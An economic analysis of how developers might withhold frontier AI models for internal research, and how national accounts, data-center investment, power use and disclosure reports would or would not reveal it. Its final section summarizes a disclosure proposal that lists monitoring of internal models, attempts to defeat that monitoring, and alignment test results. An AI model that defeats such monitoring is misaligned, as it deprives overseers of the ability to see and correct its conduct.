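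A more basic objection is that Erdil and Barnett describe the value of AI to society, while a developer cares about the part it can keep. Suppose two developers share yearly profits of $100 billion equally. One of them could spend an extra $30 billion on research to build a model worth $5 billion more to customers, and take the whole market for a year. Society would lose $25 billion on that research, but the developer would still do it because it would earn an extra $50 billion for the $30 billion it spent.

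Competition also pushes prices down, so customers keep much of the value of broad automation. According to Nolan, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts. A company that is clearly ahead can charge more, so developers may put more into research than the broader value of AI would justify.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't establish the strong version. In the example, the winner gains a market and profits by selling to it. The race gives a developer reason to put research first for a while and to delay a release if that protects its lead. A developer would keep its best models off the market indefinitely only if it wanted something other than profit, such as military power, or thought the models too dangerous to sell.

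### What each version would cost

The weak version needs no special source of money, since the developer sells its best models. The middle version is affordable too. If a new model would raise Anthropic's quarterly revenue from $17 billion to $25 billion, withholding it for six months would cost at most $16 billion in added revenue, or about 6 percent of the $252 billion. The total loss would be smaller if the company sold a student model in the meantime, and larger if rivals' products drew away existing customers. A developer can afford this repeatedly as long as the models it sells remain competitive.

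An independent developer could pay for the strong version for only about two years, and only if it had already raised as much as Anthropic. After that it would need a parent company, a government, or investors willing to provide hundreds of billions of dollars a year with no sales expected. Two years could still matter, because at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, they would bring about as much progress as four years did before October 2025. A developer could therefore fund a short burst of internal research, and the most plausible one to do so is already ahead and thinks its research is about to become fully automated.

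## How national accounts record AI research

A developer that spent two years on research without selling anything would still add to GDP, because statisticians count research as investment. They usually value it at what it cost, so they would record the same spending on wages and rented chips whether the resulting model was mediocre or far better than anything on sale.

### Research as an investment valued at cost

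Most countries calculate GDP using the System of National Accounts (SNA), a set of rules published by the United Nations and other international bodies. The 2008 edition was the first to recommend treating research spending as investment, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Deriving Capital Measures of Intellectual Property Products* (2010). Until then, statisticians had treated research as an expense, like the electricity a firm uses up while making something else. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) began counting software as investment in 1998 and research in 2013. The 2013 revision also raised the figures for earlier decades, so it changed the recorded size of the economy much more than its growth rate, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out.

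Own-account investment is a firm's production of assets for its own use, such as software or research results. These assets have no market price because they are not sold. The Australian Bureau of Statistics quotes the 2008 rule that statisticians may value own-account research at the sum of its costs, "including the cost of unsuccessful R&D". The costs are mainly wages, materials and services, usually with an allowance for a normal return on the firm's own equipment. For software, statisticians are supposed to estimate what the product would sell for and use cost only if they cannot. Estimating a market price seems very hard for a model that is better than everything on the market.

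Valuing research at cost can overstate its worth as well as understate it. Meta reportedly abandoned its large model Behemoth because it performed poorly, but under this rule the model is still valued at the full amount Meta spent on it.

The 2025 edition of the SNA mentions AI by name but keeps the existing approach to valuing it. A draft chapter, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, classifies AI as a special type of software and encourages countries to report it separately. It also treats data as a separate asset, again valued at cost when a firm produces it for itself. According to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, AI that a firm buys is valued at market prices, while AI that it makes is valued at cost.

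Training data could easily be counted twice, as data and as part of the model. In *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for the new edition, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts therefore recommends excluding the cost of training data from the value of in-house AI. The draft chapter allows an exception for a database that a firm creates solely to build one AI program and cannot reuse. Neither text settles how to treat synthetic data. The draft defines data assets as records of observed phenomena, which doesn't obviously include programming problems written by a model.

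US statistics don't follow the new rules yet. The target for adopting them is 2029–2030, according to *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA working paper (Santiago Calderón, 2026). The paper's experimental estimates suggest that counting in-house data as investment would have raised average annual growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points.

### Following $12 billion through GDP

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion of investors' money on research staff and $10 billion on rented compute in a year, also from investors, and sells nothing. The cloud company supplying the compute spends $1 billion on electricity. This example assumes that the power company buys nothing and leaves out any return on the developer's own equipment. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians add up each business's value added, which is its output minus what it buys from other businesses.

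| Business | Output | Bought from other businesses | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $1 billion | — | $1 billion |
| Cloud company | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Developer | $12 billion of research, valued at cost | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | | | $12 billion |

Adding up final spending gives the same answer. The research is the only final product, so it counts as $12 billion of investment, and the compute and electricity count only as part of it. Had the developer rented chips abroad, the $10 billion would be an import and US GDP would rise by only $2 billion. (The chips themselves count separately as investment when the cloud company buys them.)

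Under the rules American statisticians used before 2013, the internal-use scenario would have added almost nothing to GDP. The developer would have had $10 billion of purchases and no output apart from any software, so its negative value added would have offset the $10 billion of value added at the other two companies. Under the current rules, GDP includes the spending.

In practice, statisticians may miss part of the $12 billion. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain that BEA estimates research from spending surveys by the National Science Foundation. If the developer reports its rented compute as research in those surveys, the full $12 billion should count. But some of the work might count as software or data instead, and BEA's estimates for those start from labor costs. For data, Santiago Calderón writes that BEA estimates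 how much time people in each occupation spend creating the asset, multiplies that by their pay, and scales up the result to cover other costs. The scaling factor is based on the average cost structure of data-processing and programming firms. If total costs at those firms were twice their labor costs, BEA would record $2 billion of wages as $4 billion of investment, a third of what the developer spent.

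A method based on wages could badly understate investment if AI took over the research. A developer might replace half its engineers with AI agents and spend the savings on compute. Its total costs would be the same, but statisticians who estimate investment by multiplying wages by a factor would record half as much until they changed the factor.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* that when a firm rents computing power to build a lasting asset such as a model, the rent should count toward the firm's own investment. They think the existing rules already support this, but that statisticians mostly record such payments as ordinary running costs. If statisticians recorded the whole $10 billion that way, only the $2 billion of wages would remain in GDP.

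### Five times the progress for the same money

The next year, the developer again spends $2 billion on staff and $10 billion on compute, but its agents have improved enough that the research makes five times as much progress. Every number in the table stays the same, so GDP doesn't change, and neither do output-based measures such as Christiano's criterion for takeoff. If the developer instead settled for the original amount of progress and cut its budget to a fifth, recorded investment would fall by $9.6 billion.

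The sums are also small compared with US GDP, which is roughly $31 trillion. The original $12 billion is about 0.04 percent of GDP, and Anthropic's research, at the estimated $36 billion a year, is a little over 0.1 percent. So a statistician could record a frontier developer's costs perfectly and still see very little change in GDP.

Statisticians also value a chip differently depending on who uses it. In the first half of 2026, a dollar's worth of chip time added more than $5 to Anthropic's recorded output when it served customers, but about $1 when it served researchers. When a developer moves chips from customers to research, the effect on GDP depends on who the customers were. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) distinguishes final users, whose purchases count directly in GDP, from businesses, which use AI as an input to something else.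 If households lose a $5 service and research gains $1, GDP falls by $4. If the customer was a business, GDP loses whatever the business can no longer produce, which could be more or less than $5.

Company accounts treat this spending differently from national accounts. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) notes that the international accounting standard IAS 38 keeps most internally developed AI off company balance sheets unless it meets strict criteria. American accounting rules also require companies to deduct most research spending from profit immediately. The developer in the example would report a $12 billion loss in the same year that national accounts showed $12 billion of investment.

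Treating research as investment also makes a large difference to a real company's results. If about $9 billion of Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were research, this treatment would turn its $567 million operating loss into a surplus of more than $8 billion, before any deduction for older research becoming obsolete. Comparisons of a developer's profits with GDP have to allow for this difference.

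Anthropic's $1.5 trillion market value reflects expected AI capability, but GDP measures production and excludes gains in asset prices. A secret breakthrough could double a developer's value to its owners without adding anything to GDP.

### Why there is no agreed price index

In principle, statisticians could record the fivefold improvement by changing the price deflator, the index that turns spending into a quantity:

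quantity of research = spending on research / price of research

Cost-based deflators track the prices of inputs, such as engineers' pay and chip rents, sometimes with a general allowance for productivity. If neither pay nor rents changed, the deflator would stay at 100 and the quantity of research would stay at $12 billion. A deflator for the results would instead fall from 100 to 20, because each unit of progress now costs a fifth as much. The same $12 billion would buy what would have cost $60 billion last year.

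Real GDP would rise by less than the $48 billion increase measured at last year's prices. At this year's prices, last year's research was worth only $2.4 billion, so the increase is $9.6 billion. US statisticians use a Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of growth at the old and new prices, so they would record an increase of about $29 billion, or 0.09 percent of GDP.

It is difficult to agree on a unit of research progress. One candidate is effective compute, which rises as software becomes more efficient, so research keeps getting cheaper by that measure. Another is a point on a capability index. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but the company's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. If research spending grew at a similar rate, each point cost roughly twice as much as a year earlier. The price of the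 same research would therefore fall under a deflator based on effective compute and rise under one based on index points.

Estimates of price change differ enormously even for AI that customers buy at known prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared methods on thousands of posted prices for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index tracks each model's price over time. It misses most of the improvement because developers usually release a better model at about the price of the one it replaces and then leave the price alone. A hedonic index adjusts for quality, which Zhu measured with a capability score built from many benchmarks. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, instead tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability. So did Cottier and colleagues, whose results Zhu cites.

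| Method | Yearly fall in price | What unchanged spending buys a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Same models over time (Zhu) | 7% | 1.07 times as much |
| Prices adjusted for capability (Zhu) | 40% | 1.7 times as much |
| Cheapest model at each level, adjusted for longer answers (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 16 times as much |
| Cheapest model above a benchmark threshold (Cottier and colleagues) | 89% to 99.9% | 9 to 900 times as much |

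The methods cover different periods and measure different things. Tracking the cheapest model shows how quickly the best available deal improves, but many customers don't take that deal. For GDP, statisticians need an average over what people actually buy. Zhu's figure of 40 percent seems closer to that, though it is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 59 percent) and also uses list prices rather than what customers paid. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price of a completed task either, but there was little data for that test. The figures for how much text each model used came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu also applied to earlier months.

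Zhu also flagged six of the benchmarks behind the capability score because their results were consistent with leaks into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but roughly halved the estimated price decline under two of three statistical treatments. A deflator depends on how much better one model is than another, and benchmarks that rank models the same way can still give very different estimates of that difference.

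A deflator for research inside a developer would have the same problems, and there would be no prices to build it from. The guidance note on AI says improvements in an AI system's performance belong in measures of volume, but according to Highfill and colleagues, government agencies collect no price data specifically on AI products, let alone on unreleased models.

### Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP

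Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada tried to measure the whole AI sector anyway. Their May 2026 paper estimates American AI production from the amount of computing, so it includes research compute that earns no revenue. The calculation works like this:

1. Start with the electricity that AI data centers use. Combine it with the power needs and numbers of each type of chip to estimate how many hours the chips ran.
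2. Multiply those hours by what each type of chip costs to rent. This gives spending on AI compute, including an imputed rent for chips that companies own.
3. Assign half of the compute to customers and half to research, since good data on the split are scarce.
4. Adjust each half for quality. For customers, use the 94 percent yearly fall in prices. For research, use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by about two-thirds a year.

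After these adjustments, output for customers grew about 39-fold in 2025 and research output about ninefold. Combined output grew by nearly 2,300 percent, while spending grew by 142 percent.

Korinek and McKelvey then propose "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centers and AI labs sit on an island that imports electricity and human labor. The island's GDP is what it exports to people, plus what it invests in new models, minus its imports. For 2025 they count $110 billion of research compute and $164 billion of AI services, and they estimate the services figure by adding 50% to the cost of serving customers. Subtracting $23 billion for imported power and labor leaves an AI GDP of about $251 billion.

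| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP in 2023 prices | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

Some summaries confuse the first two rows. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, gives roughly $250 billion as spending on computing power, but that figure is AI GDP.

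The equal split fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for 2025 reasonably well. A larger problem for studying internal use is that the adjustment for research quality relies on a past trend in algorithmic progress, published in 2024. If AI made research five times as productive inside a developer, the estimate would stay the same until somebody measured the new rate and updated the adjustment, and the developer might keep the necessary data secret.

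AI GDP would shrink if developers moved chips from serving customers to research. If research compute counts at cost and services count at one and a half times cost, moving every chip would lower the 2025 total from $251 billion to about $207 billion. The framework makes research spending easier to see, but it would be misleading in the strong version of the scenario.

With an up-to-date deflator, research could matter for measured national growth. If the whole $110 billion had suddenly produced five times as much progress per dollar, the Fisher calculation from the last example would add about 0.9 percent to US GDP. That is large enough for economists to notice, but far from a doubling of output.

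In their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey urge statistical agencies to start building satellite accounts, which rearrange official data to show one part of the economy without changing GDP itself. A Brookings report makes a similar proposal. Highfill and colleagues explain why building these accounts will be slow. BEA's tables have no category solely for AI, though they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blades for woodworking. A government survey first asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported doing some, but later surveys have not asked consistently. Collecting new data would take many years.

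### Capability and economic value

The last figure in the table is a good reason not to take quality-adjusted output literally. In 2023 prices, AI GDP for 2025 is $31.2 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People used much more of it because it had become cheap, and many of the extra uses were worth only a little more than they cost.

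Conversable Economist makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it. If a model already answers a customer's question correctly, a model that scores 20 points higher on a mathematics benchmark adds no value for that question. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the measured improvement had passed into final products, but they call this an upper bound. They don't claim that current errors are large enough to change the headline figures materially.

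Semiconductors are a useful precedent. For decades, chips improved enormously while their share of GDP stayed modest, because prices fell nearly as fast as performance rose. Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI could eventually differ because it may replace human labor, whereas chips and the internet mostly made people more productive. This is plausible, but it applies to AI in wide use, since a model used only by its developer replaces hardly anyone outside the company.

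The objection is weaker for someone who watches AI output for early warning of danger. A model that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous whether or not customers would pay for that ability. So although economic value is the right test for claims about living standards, it is a poor test of what a developer's unreleased systems could do.

### "Dark output" is about customers

SemiAnalysis uses the term "dark output" for economic value from the use of AI that official statistics miss or distort. Some of it comes from work that AI takes over from people, such as drafting a simple will, which a lawyer used to do for $150 and AI can do for 50 cents. The rest comes from new work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as a literature review before every interview. In both cases, statisticians record the payment for AI but may miss the value of the result.

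SemiAnalysis's example of the will is sound, because a household's payment to a lawyer counts as final spending. But SemiAnalysis is wrong that GDP falls by $9,990 when a company replaces a $10,000 personnel service from an outside firm with $10 of AI use. The service is an input, so the company's savings raise its own value added, which offsets the outside firm's lost sale. GDP stays the same if the company's sales to its customers don't change.

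SemiAnalysis also estimates that current AI could substantially assist with or automate tasks with labor costs of about $1.5 trillion. It says this figure measures labor exposed to AI, not missing output, and that most of the evidence so far points to AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

Dark output would support the weak version of the internal-use scenario, in which developers sell their best models and GDP still understates the change. It provides little evidence about the other two versions, because internal research affects the accounts differently from consumer use. Recorded spending falls when a customer writes a will with AI, since a cheap purchase replaces an expensive one. A developer using AI for research adds to recorded investment with every dollar it spends on chips, but the accounts don't record how much better the next model becomes.

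## What data-center investment reveals

A developer can hide the results of its research more easily than the resources it uses. AI research needs chips, and the chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. Developers buy or rent nearly all of this from other companies, many of which report to shareholders or statisticians, so there would be records of a developer's purchases even if it published and sold nothing.

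Outsiders can already track some of this investment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. These chips have the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, which is twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and more than Epoch AI thinks any single frontier developer had at the end of 2025.

### What the large technology companies spend

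Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centers that developers use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. That brought their total since January to over $515 billion, and their forecasts imply another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December.

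| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total was about $250 billion in 2024, judging from Fitzgerald's figures, and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Levine's *AI Investment Shines in a Sluggish Economy*. The 2026 total equals about 2.3 percent of US GDP, though the companies build many of their data centers abroad. American railroad investment peaked at 2.6 percent of GDP in 1854, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026).

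These totals are only a rough guide to spending on AI. Amazon also spends heavily on warehouses and delivery, as Soto, Thieu and Allen point out in a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, measured at original cost. The totals can also be too low, because the companies increasingly lease data centers that others paid to build. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute is rent for chips that other companies own, so adding it to the table would count many of the same chips twice.

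### A $10 billion data center in GDP

Suppose an American company builds a $10 billion data center in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that server racks account for about two-thirds of the cost of a modern AI data center. They also estimate a total cost of $4.5 million per rack, including its share of the building and other equipment, so the $10 billion data center would hold about 2,200 racks with 160,000 AI chips. The table assumes that all the racks are imported and everything else comes from American suppliers.

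| Part | Cost | Investment | Imports | Added to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server racks | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion | 0 |
| Electrical systems | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 0 | $1.2 billion |
| Cooling | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 0 | $0.8 billion |
| Building | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 | $0.5 billion |
| Other | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 | $0.5 billion |
| Land | $0.3 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
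| Total | $10 billion | $9.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.0 billion |

Buying land for a data center adds nothing to GDP because nobody produced the land. Imported racks of chips add nothing on net because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports. The subtraction removes foreign production from a measure of domestic production, so it doesn't mean that importing chips shrinks the economy.

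In practice, the racks could add to GDP. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Asia, so part of what a buyer pays is income for American engineers and shareholders. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may not fully record this income as an export of services. If this income were half the price of the racks, the data center would really have added about $6.4 billion to GDP. They also warn that statisticians may mistake server purchases for ordinary running costs. In that case, statisticians would subtract the $6.7 billion from GDP as an import without having added it as investment.

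The effect on growth is smaller still. If the company builds an identical data center the following year, investment and imports are the same as before, so construction adds nothing to that year's growth. Data-center construction keeps raising growth only if spending on it keeps rising.

Once the data center opens, it starts to lose value. If the racks last five years and everything else lasts twenty, depreciation is about $1.5 billion a year. Statisticians deduct this from net domestic product but not from GDP, which is a gross measure. To stay in business, the company will have to buy new racks about every five years. In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) explain that each generation of AI hardware provides much more computing power for the money, but that companies benefit only if they keep buying. Each advance in hardware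 therefore shows up in investment.

The finished data center can add more to GDP than its construction did. At October 2025 list prices, a rack rented for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If every rack were always in use, the data center would earn $15 billion to $22 billion a year, although customers on long contracts pay much less. How much of this counts toward GDP depends, as before, on who uses the chips.

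### Why estimates of the effect on growth differ

Gizmodo reports that economists disagreed widely about how much AI investment contributed to American economic growth in 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, found that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" that year.

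Most of this disagreement is about method. Suppose that, in a $31 trillion economy, investment in computers and software rises by $150 billion in a year and imports of the same goods rise by $90 billion. Suppose also that, without the AI boom, investment would have risen by $60 billion and imports by $20 billion. Different methods applied to these invented figures give four different answers.

| Contribution to growth | Ignoring imports | After subtracting imports |
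|---|---|---|
| Whole increase | 0.48 points | 0.19 points |
| Only the part due to AI | 0.29 points | 0.06 points |

All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.48 figure is the contribution of total demand for this equipment, while 0.06 is closer to what the AI boom itself added to American production.

Subtracting imports can sharply reduce the estimated contribution of technology investment to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put that contribution at more than 1 percentage point in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points afterwards. Their net figures for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. An economist at Pantheon, quoted by Fortune (2026), similarly attributed 0.3 points of the 2.5 percent average growth in those three quarters to AI-related sectors.

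*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, made one of the higher estimates. Gizmodo reports it as 39 percent of growth in the third quarter of 2025. *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), a secondary summary, reports it as 0.97 percentage points over the first three quarters, before subtracting imports. Since 0.97 is 39 percent of 2.5, Gizmodo's figure probably covers all three quarters rather than the third alone.

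Percentages of growth can also mislead because any given contribution is a larger share of growth when growth is weak. Growth was weak in the first half of 2025 because the economy shrank in the first quarter. The Council of Economic Advisers' estimate for the same half-year, 1.3 percentage points, seems much smaller than Furman's 92 percent.

For 2026, Soto and colleagues add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Trade data don't separate imports that businesses bought as investment from those that households bought, so Soto and colleagues count only a share of the imports, based on the share of capital goods in overall trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by their estimate, AI-related investment contributed almost 1.2 points of the 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of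 2026, or 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports.

The total for AI investment still includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office software and power equipment for factories. One proposed way to exclude it is to extend the trend from before 2023 and count only spending above that trend as AI investment. But nobody knows what companies would have bought without AI, and the old trend becomes a less reliable estimate of that every year.

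In the third quarter of 2026, AI investment's net contribution to growth seems to have disappeared. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites analysts' estimates that the imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth, and concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back.

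That conclusion is wrong. Every imported chip also appears elsewhere in GDP as spending, so the import itself leaves the total unchanged. Kommersant reports that companies were buying ahead of a tariff due in December. If some of those chips were still in warehouses at the end of September, statisticians would have counted them as inventories, which Chinn's comparison leaves out. Inventories made a big difference to that quarter's growth, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). AI investment probably added to growth, but much less than the spending totals suggest.

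AI investment also affects the rest of the economy. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in homes fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter as data centers squeezed out home building. Rising share prices, on the other hand, may have encouraged people to spend more. None of the estimates above includes such effects.

The official figures are also uncertain. BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised the figure by 0.9 points a month later. That revision is larger than the net contribution of AI investment in any of these estimates.

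### Electricity

A running chip uses power no matter who owns it or what it is doing, so electricity use might look like a better measure of AI activity than GDP. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In its latest *World Energy Outlook*, the agency projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

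That is growth of roughly 16 percent a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of the difference is that the IEA's figure includes ordinary data centers, which grow slowly. Newer chips also do much more work with the same electricity. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in American AI data centers, the cost of power doubled in 2025 while physical computing power tripled.

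Electricity use can also stop growing for reasons unrelated to demand. The IEA lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on growth, so a developer that badly needs more research compute might still have to wait for a grid connection.

### What investment and power use cannot show

A company could use a $10 billion data center to answer customers' questions, recommend videos or run research agents. Switching between these uses wouldn't change the data center's cost and might barely change its power bill. Investment data therefore show how much computing power exists but not how companies divide it among these uses.

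Investment data also miss progress in software, which lets a developer do more with the same chips. In their policy brief, Korinek and McKelvey call this algorithmic progress the largest of the three forces behind the growth of AI output, ahead of more data centers and better hardware. The software loop described earlier is the part of the internal-use scenario that investment data capture least.

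Internal use can also grow much faster than investment. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace, their use would grow eightfold in a quarter, while the computing power of newly sold chips grew by about 26 percent. Such fast growth can't last long, but it can happen entirely on chips the company already has.

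Investment also reflects what companies expect to earn. They order chips and buildings a year or more before they can use them, so investment may rise well before capability does. The demand they expect may also never come. Carpinelli and colleagues consider overinvestment a real danger, especially for independent developers with no other business to support them. They also point out a risk that gets less attention, which is that a company that builds too little may have to raise prices or offer worse service, and lose customers to competitors.

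A large increase in data-center spending could come before either a breakthrough or a crash, and the spending figures would look the same at first.

### Investment without revenue

Investment tells outsiders more about internal research when they compare it with sales. Let C be a developer's total computing power, s the share it uses for research, and q its revenue per unit of computing power that serves customers. Then

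revenue = C × (1 − s) × q

Suppose a developer's total computing capacity, C, grows 2.5-fold in a year, while its revenue per unit of computing used for customers, q, stays the same. If the developer keeps using half its capacity for research, revenue also grows 2.5-fold. If it raises research's share to 80 percent, the customers' share falls from 50 to 20 percent. Customers then get the same amount of computing as before, so revenue doesn't grow. A large shift toward research would therefore appear as rising investment and power use with flat sales.

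But sales could also be flat because a company built data centers that nobody needs or gave its products away. Customer usage helps to identify giveaways, because it rises even when revenue doesn't. Chip rental prices help to identify overbuilding, because owners of idle chips will cut them.

| Investment | Power use | Customer use | Revenue | Chip rents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
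| Rising | Rising | Rising | Rising | High | Growing sales, perhaps with growing research |
| Rising | Rising | Flat | Flat | High | Internal research |
| Rising | Rising | Rising | Flat | High | Free products |
| Rising | Lagging | Flat | Flat | Falling | Overbuilding |

Anyone using this table should allow a year or two for new data centers to open and find customers. Otherwise, the early spending in every building boom will look like spending on internal research.

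The record for 2025 and 2026 fits the first row. The four companies' capital spending rose by more than 60 percent in 2025 and should rise by about 80 percent in 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reported strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Soto and colleagues find that a growing share of American businesses use AI, though other surveys suggest many of them use it only lightly. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the year to May 2026, which would be surprising if the companies had built far too much.

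The gap between the four large companies' investment and the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic is a poor measure of hidden research, even though it seems to support the internal-research explanation. In 2025 the four companies invested more than $400 billion, while the two developers together earned less than $18 billion. But much of the spending was for cloud customers, advertising systems and Amazon's warehouses. Carpinelli and colleagues put the yearly revenue of the three largest clouds at around $350 billion, most of it probably from conventional services.

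This evidence makes it unlikely that the industry as a whole moved toward the strong version of the scenario in these two years. If several leading developers had withdrawn their best models to focus on research, sales could hardly have grown so fast.

The middle version is much harder to rule out. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so its revenue grew roughly three times as fast as its compute spending. If customers' share of that compute stayed the same, each dollar of compute serving them brought in three times as much revenue as a year earlier. If their share fell from 45 to 30 percent, each dollar brought in 4.5 times as much. Total revenue would be the same either way. A developer whose models are becoming more valuable can therefore shift chips toward research while its sales grow rapidly.

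Industry-wide totals are also too large to reveal what one company does. Anthropic's research costs an estimated $36 billion a year, about 5 percent of what the four large companies plan to invest in 2026. Between January and October, those companies increased their combined forecast by about twice Anthropic's annual research cost. Safe Superintelligence has raised roughly $8 billion, about 1 percent of the four companies' planned 2026 investment.

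If a large developer switched its existing chips from customers to research next week, investment and power use would probably stay the same. Customers would notice first, because they would lose access or face much higher prices. A public company would have to report the lost revenue within a few months, but a private one might not have to.

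## What disclosure and outside inspection can show

Outsiders can find out directly how a developer uses its chips and how fast its research is going only through the company's own reports, evaluators working inside the company, or laws that force it to answer. All three existed in some form by December 2026, but most were designed to reveal safety problems rather than the pace of research.

### What companies could report

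In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three co-authors propose that developers report four kinds of information about the models that do AI research and other privileged work inside the company.

| Category | Examples | What it would show about hidden progress |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research benchmarks; how internal models differ from those on sale | How far customers are behind |
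| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | How much research the company has automated |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of alignment tests | Little |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company handles incidents | Little, apart from how widely staff use a model |

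If a company disclosed that its best internal model scored 90 percent on a research benchmark and its best released model scored 60, outsiders would learn of a gap that they couldn't see in revenue figures. But Charnock and colleagues note that the two benchmarks they suggest may be approaching saturation. Once both models score close to the maximum, the gap in scores shrinks even if the gap in ability is growing.

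Under the proposal, companies would also report the share of internal inference that goes to models doing privileged work. This share is a poor guide to a company's research effort. Suppose one developer uses 10 percent of its compute for internal inference, and 90 percent of that goes to such models. Another uses 40 percent, and 50 percent of that goes to such models. The first would report the higher share, although it devotes only 9 percent of its total compute to privileged work and the second devotes 20 percent.

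None of the questions would reveal the release gap. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each model had been in use, but gave that question lower priority. They suggest that companies unwilling to answer everything start with four disclosures. Only two of those relate to hidden progress: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, and how much of the training process people review.

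Developers could put these answers in the system cards they publish with new models, but a model that never goes on sale may not get one. The paper therefore recommends a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A lot could change in 90 days if research is moving as fast as METR estimated at Anthropic.

Outsiders would also have to trust the reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later embarrass them. That seems too optimistic, since a misleading record would embarrass them only if someone learned the truth. The public learned what Anthropic wrote about its speed-up in a private risk report only because METR had read the report.

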